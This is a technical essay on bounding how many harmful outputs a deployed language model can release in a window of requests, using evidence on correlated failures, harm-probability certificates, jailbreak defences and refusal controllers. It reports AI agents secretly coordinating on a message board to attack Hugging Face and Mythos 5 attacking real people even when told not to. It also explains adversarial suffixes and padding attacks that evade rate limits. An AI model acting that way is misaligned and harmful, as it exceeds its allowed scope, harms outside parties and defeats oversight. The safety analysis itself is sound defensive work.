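The best-documented case of sharing involves AI agents, programs in which a language model works on a task over many steps. In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, intending to keep them isolated from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated over an improvised message board. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The attack spread much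 as a working request would, with one agent finding a method, another reproducing it and posting the result, and hundreds then dropping other projects to join in.

Of the 1,200 agents, 700 (58%) joined the attack. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began joined it. If each agent had decided independently, with a 58% chance of joining, about 311 of the 533 would have joined, give or take 23, instead of 480 or more. Part of the gap arises because the 1,200 include agents that were not active during the attack. This is also a form of clustering, because the harmful actions came from whichever agents were running when a working method appeared.

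Some of the agents might have misbehaved at the same time even without the board, because those that looked for ways to cheat usually had a task that was, by mistake, impossible to solve. METR's data also cover only agents that used the board, and METR relied on AI agents, which it calls often unreliable, to do much of the reading of over a thousand long transcripts. The unit counted is also different, since joining an attack is one decision in a long run of actions and not the answer to a user's request. The case is good evidence that sharing can synchronise failures, but it gives no estimate of how often sharing among human users does so.

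### Copies of one model

Copies of a model can also fail together without communicating. They have the same trained weights, so a situation that makes one copy fail will probably make others fail too.

This happens with ordinary mistakes. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, runs several checks on each task. In all 15 models tested, failed checks clustered within tasks more than independent errors would, even after adjustment for task difficulty. The paper attributes this to misunderstandings that spoil a whole task at once. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 34 faulty programs, including 11 from one model and 6 from another, in which the same faulty reasoning recurred within a model. Programs with the same underlying fault sometimes failed on different inputs, which made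 their failures look more independent than they were. None of these errors was the kind of harmful output that a window limit counts, but errors can share a cause whether or not they are harmful.

For harmful behaviour, a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives some numbers. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, all of them in just 10 of the runs. If the 19 actions had fallen on runs at random, the expected number of runs affected would be

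122 × (1 − (121/122)^19) ≈ 18

Much of this clustering comes from differences between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. There is also some clustering within Mythos 5's runs. If its 17 actions were scattered at random over the 43 runs, they would fall in about 14 of them, and the chance of their falling in nine or fewer is about 1 in 3,000.

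These odds don't measure how alike the copies were. AISI says that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and that they arose mainly from one sustained effort by a single agent, so the total depends on how one divides that effort into actions. Some runs were also linked, because later agents found and reused accounts and other material that an earlier one had left in public. In some runs, a faulty task description led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the intended scope. Still, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that four separate Mythos 5 runs independently took the same kind of unsanctioned step.

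A follow-up in simulation gives a cleaner test, because the copies could not influence each other. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) returned to the moment just before the most serious attack. An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers edited the summary from that moment and let fresh copies continue from it, with simulated responses in place of the real internet. They made 16 edits indicating that the target was a real person unconnected with the exercise, and Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples (12%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 31%).

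Once the situation is fixed, the copies may well be strictly independent, like repeated tosses of a loaded coin. But for an operator who doesn't know which situations make failure likely, one failure raises the probability of the next, as with the repeated request in the Beta model. An adversarial user who finds such a situation can send it to as many copies as the provider will run.

A provider that moves its whole service to another model could change p for every user on the same day, because models differ in how often they attempt harmful actions. Järviniemi and colleagues also placed eight models in 100 similar simulated scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models each did so in 1% of runs or less.

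The percentages do not transfer to public services. Every scenario was a hacking exercise, and in both the simulations and the original test, AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might act differently with real ones. Several of the newer Anthropic models often suspected that their behaviour was being tested, which could partly explain their low rates.

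## Measuring and certifying the risk of a single request

The window calculation holds even with adaptive users, shared prompts and copies of one model, provided that the probability of harm on each request is at most p given any history. The proof is a few lines long, but establishing such a p for a real model is much harder.

### Why a worst-case probability is enough

The proof adds imaginary failures to the real stream until every request carries the same risk. Let q_t be the conditional harm probability of request t, so that q_t ≤ p. Put a mark on request t if its output is harmful. If the output is harmless, toss a separate biased coin, which no user sees, and mark the request anyway with probability (p − q_t)/(1 − q_t). Given everything that came before, the probability of a mark is

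q_t + (1 − q_t) × (p − q_t)/(1 − q_t) = p

Each output is marked with probability p whatever happened earlier, so the marks are independent trials. Every harmful output has a mark, so no window can contain more harmful outputs than marks. The chance that some window contains more than k harmful outputs is therefore at most the chance that some window contains more than k marks. Probabilists call this a coupling because it runs two random processes side by side so that one never exceeds the other.

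For instance, if p is 1% and the next request has a true risk of 0.4%, the coin marks a harmless output about 0.6% of the time. Users can choose their requests by any rule, including one that depends on every earlier answer, because the rule affects only q_t.

With p = 1%, a window of 1,000 requests contains 10 marks on average. Over a million requests, the bound by first harmful output gives a chance of at most 0.019 that some window contains more than 28 marks, and at most 0.002 that some window contains more than 30. An operator who could establish a worst-case p of 1% could therefore promise a limit of about 30. The table gives the smallest limit this bound supports for other values of p, with w = 1,000, a million requests and δ = 0.05.

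| Worst-case p | Average per window at that p | Smallest limit k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 28 |
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 150 |
| 1 in 2 | 500 | about 580 |

When p is small, most of the limit is an allowance for chance clusters of harmful outputs. When p is 10% or more, the limit is not far above the average, and only lowering p can reduce it much.

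The argument can allow for some requests whose risk exceeds p. If no window contains more than m of them, adding m to the limit covers them, even if all m produce harmful outputs. This helps with occasional risky requests, but not against a user who finds one and fills a window with it, because m is then as large as the window.

For many services the condition is simpler. A model with fixed weights samples each answer independently given its input, which includes the conversation so far and anything the service has stored about the user. Earlier events can change the risk only by changing the input, so the operator needs p(x), the probability of a harmful answer to input x, to be at most p for every x that anyone can send.

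### Sampling one input many times

The direct way to estimate p(x) is to send x repeatedly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and scores of at least 0.75 counted as harmful. Judged only by their most likely answers, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe. After 10,000 samples, Qwen had given at least one harmful answer to 63.9% of requests, about ten percentage points fewer than Llama. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

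Olmo-3-7B did best of the five models, giving no harmful answers to about 82% of the requests. Even for those requests, 10,000 harmless answers only limit p to at most about 9 in 10,000, if the 95% confidence has to hold for all 313 requests together. According to the table, that supports a window limit of 8. The upper limit on p is higher for the other 18% of requests.

Plain sampling takes many draws when harm is rare, so the paper uses importance sampling, which draws answers from a copy of the model altered to make harmful answers more likely. Each harmful answer gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original and 1 in 2 under the copy. In 500 draws, the copy produces it about 250 times, each with a weight of 1/5,000. Counting all other draws as zero,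 the average weight is about 1 in 10,000, which matches the answer's probability under the original. The original itself would most likely not produce the answer at all in 500 draws. On the paper's test sets, importance sampling matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

The result is an estimate, not an upper bound. If the copy almost never gives some kind of harmful answer that the original gives, the estimate will usually be too low, and nothing in the data will show it. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

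A larger difficulty is that rewording a request can greatly change its risk. In the paper's test of this effect, another model, Grok-3, wrote 25 innocent rewordings of each of 309 requests. For one request about spreading hostile attitudes, Phi-4's estimated risk was about 1 in a million in the original wording and 19% in the worst rewording. Qwen2.5-7B's went from 2 in 10,000 to 45%. A test of only the original wording would have supported a very low p, even though a user who happened to phrase the question differently could have faced a much higher risk.

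Testing every wording separately is not feasible. To show that p is at most 1% for each of 313 inputs, with 95% confidence that all the limits hold at once, a tester needs 870 clean answers per input. For a million inputs, the tester needs 1,673 per input, or about 1.7 billion in total. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows 10^100 possible prompts of just 20 tokens.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (July 2026) computes a lower and an upper limit on p for a single prompt, but only the lower limit is certain. The method treats the possible answers as a tree in which each branch is a possible next token, weighted by the probability the model assigns to it. It assumes that once a partial answer is harmful, every continuation is harmful too. The search can therefore stop there and add the partial answer's probability to a running total.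 This total is the lower limit, since it can't exceed p however little of the tree the search explores.

In the paper's experiments on small open models, with a budget of 1,000 tokens per run, the lower limits ranged from 0 to about 1.3 in a million. The upper limits, calculated from ordinary sampling with the Clopper–Pearson method, ranged from 3.8% to 28%. They were this high because 1,000 tokens covered only about 11 to 95 answers, all of them harmless. In most of the experiments, the judge was a list of forbidden words.

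The same tree could in principle give a guaranteed upper limit on the risk. To guarantee a risk of at most p, the search would have to find complete harmless answers whose probabilities add up to at least 1 − p. For p = 1%, that total is 99%, which is infeasible to reach unless the model nearly always gives one of a few stock refusals.

The lower limits can still rule out some promises. If a prompt has a p of at least 1.3 in a million and a user sends it a million times, the chance of at least one harmful output is above 0.7, so an operator could not promise zero harmful outputs to a user who is free to do this.

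### Prompts and conversations drawn at random

Since nobody can test every input, several methods draw inputs at random and make a claim about the whole population. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) defines T as the number of answers a model gives to a prompt up to and including the first unsafe one. For each new prompt, the method predicts a lower limit L, set so that T is at least L with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A prompt with L = 1,000 should produce at least 999 safe answers before an unsafe one.

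A regression model first predicts L from the prompt, and the method then corrects the predictions using a set of calibration prompts. Drawing thousands of answers to every calibration prompt would take too much compute, so the method samples some prompts more than others. It might, for example, draw 1,000 answers for a random tenth of the prompts and none for the rest, and count each sampled prompt ten times. The tester has to set the number of answers for each prompt before seeing any of them, because stopping early on prompts that look safe would bias the result.

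Large weights of this kind weaken the guarantee. With 10,000 calibration prompts, a target of 90%, and 95% confidence that the calibration succeeds, Davidov and colleagues' theorem guarantees about 85% if the method samples every prompt fully, so that no weight exceeds 1. The guarantee falls to about 65% with weights of up to 10.

The theorem allows any dependence among the answers to one prompt. It can cover an attack that rewrites the prompt after each refusal, if the tester ran the same attack during calibration. But the starting prompts must be independent draws from one population, and the 90% guarantee is an average over that population. A tenth of the prompts could produce unsafe answers on the first attempt, and those are the prompts an attacker looks for. The guarantee also covers only the attempts before the first unsafe answer, whereas breaking a window limit takes k + 1 unsafe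 answers.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses its estimates to predict the riskiest prompt among n new ones. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a p of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n independent prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

The paper estimated F from 30% of its 7,725 rewordings and accurately predicted the risk in the other 70%. This may be an easy test, because the description suggests the random split was by wording rather than by request, in which case most requests had rewordings on both sides.

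By the formula, a low limit on p is unlikely to hold for every prompt in a long stream. If 1 prompt in 1,000 has a p above 10%, a stream of 1,000 prompts has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a stream of a million will include about 1,000. The window limit can still allow for them if they arrive at random, because they are exceptions of the kind described earlier. According to the table, a window of 1,000 will rarely contain more than 8 of them, so adding 8 to the limit is enough. The forecast doesn't apply to a user who collects such prompts.

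The condition on p also covers every history, and a test of single questions misses that part. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, certify the risk of whole conversations. They built 68 scenarios, 28 involving chemical or biological harm and 40 involving cybercrime, each with a harmful goal and 100 related but milder questions. They then defined four ways of drawing a random conversation:

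- questions in random order, a fifth of them preceded by a jailbreak, which is text designed to get past a model's refusals
- a path through questions that resemble each other
- the same kind of path, ending on a question close to the harmful goal
- a path that tends to move towards the goal after an answer and away from it after a refusal

Each combination of scenario and method of drawing conversations was tested with 50 conversations, which gave a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the chance that at least one answer in a conversation was catastrophic. A second model, GPT-4o, judged the answers.

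The lowest median upper limit for any of the six models was 7.1%, for Amazon's Nova Premier in the cybercrime scenarios. No model could have scored lower, because 7.1% is the upper limit when none of 50 conversations is harmful. An upper limit of 1% would have required 368 conversations with none harmful. With p at 7.1%, the window calculation supports a limit of 114 harmful conversations in any 1,000, and each of those can contain several harmful outputs.

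The result depends heavily on how the tester draws the conversations. For Claude Sonnet 4 in the cybercrime scenarios, the median interval was 2.8% to 20.5% for random questions with jailbreaks, and 19.5% to 46.7% for paths that ended near the harmful goal. Wang and colleagues also sent the questions one at a time, without conversation history. In 95 of the 160 combinations of cybercrime scenario and distribution, the certified lower limit for Claude Sonnet 4 was more than five percentage points above the rate for single questions. They report that models often refused a question on its own but answered it in the middle of a conversation, even when the other questions had little to do with it.

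The fourth kind of conversation shows that a certificate can cover a user who adapts to refusals. But the tester has to write down the user's strategy in advance. The certificate covers only that strategy, so p can be higher for someone who uses a better one.

### Certificates for whole sets of inputs

A different kind of certificate covers every input in a defined set, including those an attacker picks. *Certifying LLM Safety Against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early one for language models, called erase-and-check. It addresses an attack in which a user adds a string of tokens, often gibberish, to a harmful request so that the model no longer refuses it.

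The method uses a filter that labels prompts harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the original prompt and on every version made by erasing the last token, the last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter flags any of them, the system treats the prompt as harmful. Suppose an attacker appends up to d tokens to a harmful request P that the filter recognises. One of the versions checked is then P itself, so the filter will flag it whatever tokens the attacker chose.

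With Llama 2 as the filter and d = 20, the method had a certified detection rate of 92% on harmful prompts and labelled 94% of safe prompts correctly. With a small classifier trained for the task, the figures were 100% and 98%. The harmful prompts came from a standard list of plainly worded requests.

For a request in the covered set, the system refuses and p is 0. The set consists of harmful requests that the filter already recognises, with up to d tokens added. It excludes requests that the filter misses, rewordings that it doesn't recognise, and harmless-looking questions that get a harmful answer. The certificate gives no limit on p for these. A detection rate of 92% therefore doesn't mean a p of 8%, since a user can find one of the missed requests and send it repeatedly.

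Extending the set takes much more computation. For a prompt of 100 tokens and d = 20, the method runs the filter 21 times if the added tokens are all at the end, about 2,000 times if they can form a block anywhere in the prompt, and more than 10^20 times if they can be scattered among the other tokens. More checks also mean more chances to flag a safe prompt by mistake.

SmoothLLM, another defence from 2023, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt, collects the model's answers, and returns one that agrees with the majority. Attack strings tend to be fragile, so the attack fails in most of the altered copies. The original certificate assumes that an attack always fails once k or more characters of the added string have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two 7-billion-parameter models and found that the attack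 success rate fell gradually as more characters changed, with some attacks surviving many changes. They replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack survives k or more changes with probability at most ε.

In their worked example, a prompt has 240 characters, of which the last 100 are the attack string. The defence changes 24 characters in each of ten copies, and k = 6 and ε = 0.05. At least six of the changes fall within the attack string 97.8% of the time, so each copy resists the attack with probability at least

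0.95 × 0.978 = 0.929

The attack succeeds only if it works on six or more of the ten copies. By Kumarappan and Mehrotra's formula, the chance of this is at most about 1 in 48,000. They make a far more modest claim, only that ten copies meet their 95% target. A worst-case p of 1 in 48,000 would be better than the first row of the table.

The guarantee depends heavily on ε. If an attack survives half of such changes instead of 5%, the same formula allows it to succeed about 40% of the time. Kumarappan and Mehrotra chose ε from a curve fitted to the average success rate of known attacks, but their theorem requires a value that holds for the particular attack string in use. A string that survives changes more often than average can have a much larger ε, and attackers have a strong incentive to look for one. Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that PAIR, an attack that rewords requests in ordinary language,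 would need a higher k than the gibberish strings in the example. They also assume that the attacker can't adjust the string to the random changes.

### What the limits on filtering exclude

Some theoretical results prove that filters can't remove all harm. The window calculation allows p to be above zero, so these results would undermine it only if they also ruled out a small p.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, combine theorems with an experiment on filters that draw up to q answers from a model and use a simple risk score to choose which to release. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the share of harmful answers to adversarial prompts fell from 42% at q = 1 to 28% at q = 16 and 26% at q = 64 with the filter that usually did best. For a 120-billion-parameter model, it fell from 24% to 12% and then 9% with the same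 filter. Dutt and colleagues describe this as a plateau above zero.

The experiment doesn't show that a floor exists, because all nine combinations of model and filter in the table were still improving by two or three percentage points between q = 16 and q = 64. Choosing among several answers could in principle work better than this. If each answer independently had a 42% chance of being harmful and the score recognised harm perfectly, the chance that all 16 were harmful would be below 1 in a million. The remaining 28% must come from prompts to which the model nearly always gives a harmful answer, from a score that misses harm, or from both. Answers were labelled harmful by keyword, so some of the remainder may also be labelling error. Better filters, or the option to refuse when no answer looks safe, could lower these rates.

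Their theorems differ in what they rule out. One covers training that makes harmful answers less likely without setting any probability to exactly zero. Any answer that was possible before such training remains possible, so the theorem rules out only p = 0, and p could still be 10^-30. Another gives a floor proportional to d/m, where d measures the complexity of the harmful set and m is the number of queries the filter makes. This floor applies to a specially chosen problem, and making ten times as many queries reduces it to a tenth.

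The main proposition is that for any fixed budget q, there is a positive rate of harm that no filter can get below. It doesn't specify this rate. It is too broad as worded, because a filter that always returns the same refusal causes no harm. The proposition can hold only for filters that must release one of the model's own answers, so it doesn't apply to a system that can refuse.

A stronger kind of result comes from cryptography. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove that some models can't be protected by any filter that runs much faster than the model itself. For each of these models, there are harmful prompts that such a filter can't tell apart from ordinary ones, so a filter that lets ordinary prompts through must let these through almost as often. For an attacker who knows how to produce them, p could be close to 1. The proof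 relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that certain puzzles take a long time to solve by any method.

This excludes a small p only for models that have this property, and the proof deliberately constructs such models. The proof doesn't show that any particular deployed model is one of them. It rules out a fast filter that works for every model without access to the model's internals, so a developer can't certify a small p from the filter's quality alone and also needs evidence about the model. Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering requires computing resources comparable to the model's and access to its weights.

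Their result on outputs shows that a model can produce answers whose harm appears only later, and which no efficient filter can distinguish from safe answers, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. A judge that has to label answers as they come out would call them harmless. The labelled p could then be tiny and the operator could keep to the window limit, with no limit on the number of answers that actually do harm.

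## Proofs for systems that refuse once a budget is spent

A system that refuses once its budget of harmful outputs is spent does not need a value for p. The number of outputs the judge labels harmful is certain to stay within the window limit, even if a user knows a request that produces harm every time.

Methods that withhold a language model's answers often guarantee less than this. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) limits the expected risk of submitting a wrong answer, averaged over calibration sets, new problems and the randomness of the model. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives each input a "risk budget", but the system can't use it up because it is a rate, the highest tolerable frequency of bad outputs when the model answers that input repeatedly.

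### The simplest controller

The controller refuses a request if k of the previous w − 1 requests produced harmful outputs, and otherwise releases the model's answer. If there have been fewer than w − 1 requests so far, it counts over all of them.

Suppose k = 2, w = 5, and outputs 1 and 3 are harmful. At request 4, two of the three earlier outputs are harmful, so the controller refuses. It refuses request 5 for the same reason. At request 6, output 1 no longer counts, so the controller answers again.

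We can prove by contradiction that the limit always holds. If some window of w requests contained more than k harmful outputs, at least k of them would come before the last one, all within the w − 1 requests just before it. The controller would have counted them and refused the last request. A refusal is harmless, which contradicts the assumption that the last output was harmful, so no such window exists.

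The proof holds however the requests are produced, as long as one controller counts all the outputs together. Users can adapt to every answer, share requests that worked, or send them to many copies of the model at once.

A controller can't be more permissive and still provide the same certainty. If the last w − 1 requests already included k harmful outputs, releasing another harmful answer would break the limit, so the controller could safely answer only if it could rule out harm in advance.

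The proof assumes that each output's label arrives before the next decision. If a judge could correctly label every draft before its release, the budget would be unnecessary, because the system could withhold every harmful draft. The budget is useful when evidence of harm arrives after release, for example from a slower, more careful reviewer or from a complaint.

### When labels arrive late

Let d be the label delay, the number of requests that arrive after an output is produced and before its label is available. The controller makes each decision without the labels of the last d outputs. If it counts only outputs already labeled harmful, the guaranteed limit rises from k to k + d.

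The proof again starts from the last harmful output in a window. When the controller released it, at most k − 1 of the earlier outputs in the window had harmful labels. Up to d more could have been harmful without a label. Adding the last output itself gives at most

(k − 1) + d + 1 = k + d

A user who gets a harmful output on every request from the start reaches this number exactly. With k = 5 and d = 1,000, the label for the fifth harmful output arrives too late to stop request 1,005, so the controller releases 1,005 harmful outputs in a row. The limit is therefore 1,005 instead of 5 in a window of 10,000 requests, and there is no limit in a window of 1,000, since every output in it can be harmful.

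A delay of 1,000 requests lasts only 100 seconds on a service that receives ten requests a second, which gives a person little time to read and judge an answer.

The controller can restore the original limit by counting every released output as harmful until its label arrives. The count then includes every harmful output in the window, labeled or not, so the first proof applies unchanged. However, the system answers very few requests. Any d + 1 consecutive requests can include at most k releases, because when the controller considers the last release, the earlier ones are still unlabeled and each takes up a unit of the budget. (If the delay is longer than the window, the system can release k answers per w requests.) With k = 5 and d = 1,000, it answers at most 5 of every 1,001 requests and refuses at least 99.5% of the traffic, even if the model never produces a harmful output. Each output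 labeled harmful continues to take up a unit of the budget until it leaves the window.

A bound on the conditional harm probability offers a compromise between these two rules. Suppose that p is at most 1 in 1,000 given any history, and that the controller counts only labelled harm, with k = 5, d = 1,000 and w = 10,000. By the bound by first harmful output, the chance that some run of 1,001 consecutive requests in a stream of a million contains more than 8 harmful outputs is at most about 1%. If no run does, the last harmful output in a window and the 1,000 requests before it include at most 8 harmful outputs. The controller had counted at most 4 others when it released that last one, so the window contains at most 12. With the same confidence, the bound on p alone would give a limit of 27, and the controller alone would give a limit of 1,005.

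### What the window counts

The controller counts refused requests as part of the window. This might seem too lenient, because refusals push old harmful outputs out of the count without any evidence that the system is safe again. A stricter design would count the last w − 1 released outputs and ignore refusals.

This design can shut the system down permanently. Once k of the last w − 1 released outputs are harmful, the controller refuses the next request. A refusal doesn't add a released output, so the count stays at k and the controller refuses every later request too. To restore service, the operator has to add an exception, such as a manual reset after an investigation or an expiry date for old harmful outputs, and the guarantee then depends on how that exception works.

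Counting requests avoids the lock but allows padding. A user sends k requests that produce harm and then w − k harmless ones, such as simple sums. Refused requests also move the window forward, so the padding works even if the system doesn't answer the sums. After w requests the budget is full again, and the user can repeat the cycle indefinitely. With k = 5 and w = 1,000, a million requests can yield 5,000 harmful outputs without breaking the limit. On a busy service, other people's requests move the window forward too, so the user doesn't need to send the padding.

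A careful user can also use padding against the stricter design. Repeatedly sending k − 1 requests that produce harm and then w − k harmless ones keeps the count below k, so the system never locks. The user gets k − 1 harmful outputs in every w − 1 releases, almost as many as before. Ordinary users, however, can shut the service down by accidentally causing one harmful output too many.

An attacker can pad harmful requests with harmless ones and keep getting harmful outputs without breaking the limit, because "at most k in any w" permits a long-run rate of k/w. If k/w is 0.005, that is 5,000 harmful outputs in a million requests. An operator who can't accept that many needs a second limit on the total, or a smaller k/w. Separate budgets for each account would stop one user from using up the budget that everyone shares, but would permit more harm in total.

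### Conformal control with a fixed step

The budget controller answers every request until the budget is spent, then refuses all later ones. A more gradual controller tightens its filter a little after each harmful output and loosens it a little after each harmless one. The best-known rule of this kind comes from *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021), and PromptShift-CRC applies the same update to language models.

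Gibbs and Candès wanted to make forecasts with honest error margins when the data keep changing. At each step their method gives a set of plausible values for the next observation, such as tomorrow's volatility of a stock price. It makes an error if the true value falls outside the set. The method works as follows:

1. It keeps a level α_t, which starts at the target error rate α. A lower level gives a larger set.
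2. It forms the set from past data at the current level. At a level below 0 the set contains every value, so an error is impossible. At a level above 1 the set is empty, so an error is certain.
3. It observes the true value and sets err_t to 1 for an error and 0 otherwise.
4. It updates the level with a fixed step size γ: α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

With α = 1% and γ = 0.05, an error lowers the level by 0.0495 and a success raises it by 0.0005, so 99 successes offset one error.

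The level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Each update changes it by less than γ, and if it drops below 0, the next step can't be an error, so the level rises again. The same reasoning gives the upper bound. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains a closely related proof in the same way, as a count of errors that must move back toward its target whenever it gets too far away.

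As with PromptShift-CRC, adding up the updates over a window, from request s + 1 to request s + w, limits its errors. All the levels between the first and the last cancel (mathematicians call such a sum telescoping), which gives

errors in the window = αw + (α_(s+1) − α_(s+w+1))/γ ≤ αw + (1 + 2γ)/γ

For α = 1%, γ = 0.05 and w = 1,000, the limit is 10 + 22 = 32 errors. Gibbs and Candès state the result only for the first T steps, as a bound on how far the average error rate can be from α.

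Their own experiments used a much smaller step, γ = 0.005, because a larger one makes the level swing more. They forecast the volatility of stock prices with a target error rate of 10% and measured the error rate over windows of 500 trading days, or about two years. The guarantee allows 252 errors in a window of that length, about five times the target of 50. For the four stocks they plotted, the observed rate always stayed within the variation that independent 10% errors would produce. They chose these four out of twelve because a version with a fixed level clearly failed on them, as it did for Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. The method can therefore do much better in practice than its worst-case limit, but stock prices don't respond to the forecaster the way an adversarial user responds to a filter.

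### Adapting the rule to harmful outputs

The system can control harm by using the level to set how strict a filter is. At level 1 it releases every draft, at lower levels it withholds the drafts with the highest risk scores, and at 0 or below it refuses everything. An error is now a harmful output that the system releases.

The upper end of the range has to change for language models. Gibbs and Candès keep the level below 1 + γ by giving an empty set, which is certain to be wrong. A language model can't do the equivalent, which would be to produce harm on purpose. The level therefore keeps rising as long as the model does no harm. After a million harmless requests, it has risen by 500, and the model can then produce about 10,100 harmful outputs in a row before the level returns to 0.

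Capping the level at 1 solves this. The cap can only make a later level lower than the update would have made it, so the telescoping sum still gives an upper limit on the number of errors:

harmful outputs in the window ≤ αw + (1 + γ)/γ

With the same numbers as before, this is 10 + 21 = 31. If the level is at the cap and every answer is harmful, the controller releases 21 harmful outputs before it starts to refuse, and then about one per 100 requests.

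The budget controller with k = 10 also has a long-run rate of at most 1%, and it never allows more than 10 harmful outputs in 1,000 requests, compared with a limit of 31 for the conformal controller. The conformal controller's advantage is that it can withhold the riskiest drafts first and keep answering the other requests, but this only helps if the risk score is informative. With a useless score, its limit still holds, but the filter withholds harmless and harmful drafts alike.

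Late labels loosen the conformal controller's limit as much as the budget controller's. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (Wang and Hyndman, 2026) studies forecasts several steps ahead, where the error of a forecast becomes known only after those steps have passed. Its bound on the total number of errors grows by one for each extra step of delay. By the same reasoning, a delay of d requests adds d to the capped controller's limit, because up to d harmful outputs can be released but not yet labeled when the level reaches 0. With d = 1,000, the limit rises from 31 to 1,031, so it no longer constrains a window of 1,000 requests.

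### Why shrinking steps lose the limit

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, prove that with a fixed step, the method keeps returning empty sets and all-inclusive sets forever, even on independent data from a single source. A filter with the same problem would keep switching between releasing everything and refusing everything. They instead shrink the step over time, which makes the threshold settle at its ideal value when the data are independent and from a single source, and still brings the average error rate toward the target on arbitrary data.

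The guarantee for windows gets weaker as the step shrinks. If scores lie between 0 and B and η_t is the step at time t, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that by time T the total number of errors differs from αT by at most

(B + η_1)/η_T

This bound grows as η_T shrinks, but the average rate still approaches α because the bound grows more slowly than T. The same bound limits the excess errors in any window that ends at T, but for a window it has to be small compared with w, which stays fixed as T grows.

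For example, let B = 1 and let the step at time t be t^(−0.6), a decay rate that the theorems cover. At request one million, the step is about 0.00025. Even if all of the next 1,000 outputs are harmful, the threshold moves by only a quarter of its range. The bound allows almost 8,000 errors above the target, far more than the window can hold. By that point, a single error barely moves the threshold, which is sensible for steady data but dangerous if an attack begins.

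Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow the operator to reset the step to a larger value when the data seem to have changed, but someone must first notice the change, and harmful outputs accumulate in the meantime. A simpler remedy is to stop shrinking the step at some minimum η_min. Any window of w requests then has at most αw + (B + η_1)/η_min errors. With B = 1, η_1 = 1, η_min = 0.05 and a target α of 1%, a window of 1,000 requests has at most 50 errors. A smaller η_min would make the threshold steadier but raise this limit.

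### From cumulative bounds to windows

The problem with shrinking steps is part of a more general one, which is that a bound on the cumulative rate of harmful outputs does not limit the rate in each window. If a million harmless outputs are followed by 10,000 harmful ones, the cumulative rate stays below 1% throughout, but every output in the last ten non-overlapping windows of 1,000 requests is harmful.

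A cumulative guarantee does limit windows if it is two-sided, meaning that the total can be neither too high nor too low. Let N(T) be the number of errors among the first T requests, and suppose that N(T) always lies within D(T) of αT. A window starting after request s has the most errors when the total is as low as possible at its start and as high as possible at its end. Subtracting one from the other gives

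N(s + w) − N(s) ≤ αw + D(s + w) + D(s)

Wang and Hyndman derive this bound for their forecasting method. They warn that it may be useless for windows of fixed length, because D can keep growing while w stays the same. If D(T) were the square root of T, it would be 1,000 after a million requests, and the bound would allow about 2,000 errors above the target in a window of 1,000 requests.

With the fixed-step method, D stays constant. For α = 1% and γ = 0.05, with the level starting at α, Gibbs and Candès's theorem gives D = 20.8, and subtracting the bounds at the window's two endpoints allows up to 51 errors in 1,000 requests. The direct calculation gave a tighter limit of 32 because it uses the actual range of the level, whereas the subtraction takes the worst case at each endpoint separately.

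The lower half of a two-sided guarantee requires a minimum number of errors, which makes sense for forecasts but not for harm. To stay within 20.8 of the target after a million requests, a system must have made at least 9,979 errors. A forecaster can meet this minimum harmlessly by sometimes giving an interval that is too narrow, but an operator of a language model wants as few harmful outputs as possible. Without the minimum, a system that produces few harmful outputs builds up credit that would allow a burst of them later. The cap on the level limits such a burst by discarding credit beyond a fixed amount.

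In Wang and Hyndman's experiments, local error rates stayed much closer to the target than the bounds require. In one set of simulations with a 10% target, the error rate over 500 observations differed from the target by less than 0.3 percentage points on average. If the errors had been independent, the average difference would have been about 1.1 points, so feedback spread the errors more evenly than chance would. The simulated random process behaved the same way throughout, so these results don't show how the method would perform under attack.

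### Regret on every interval

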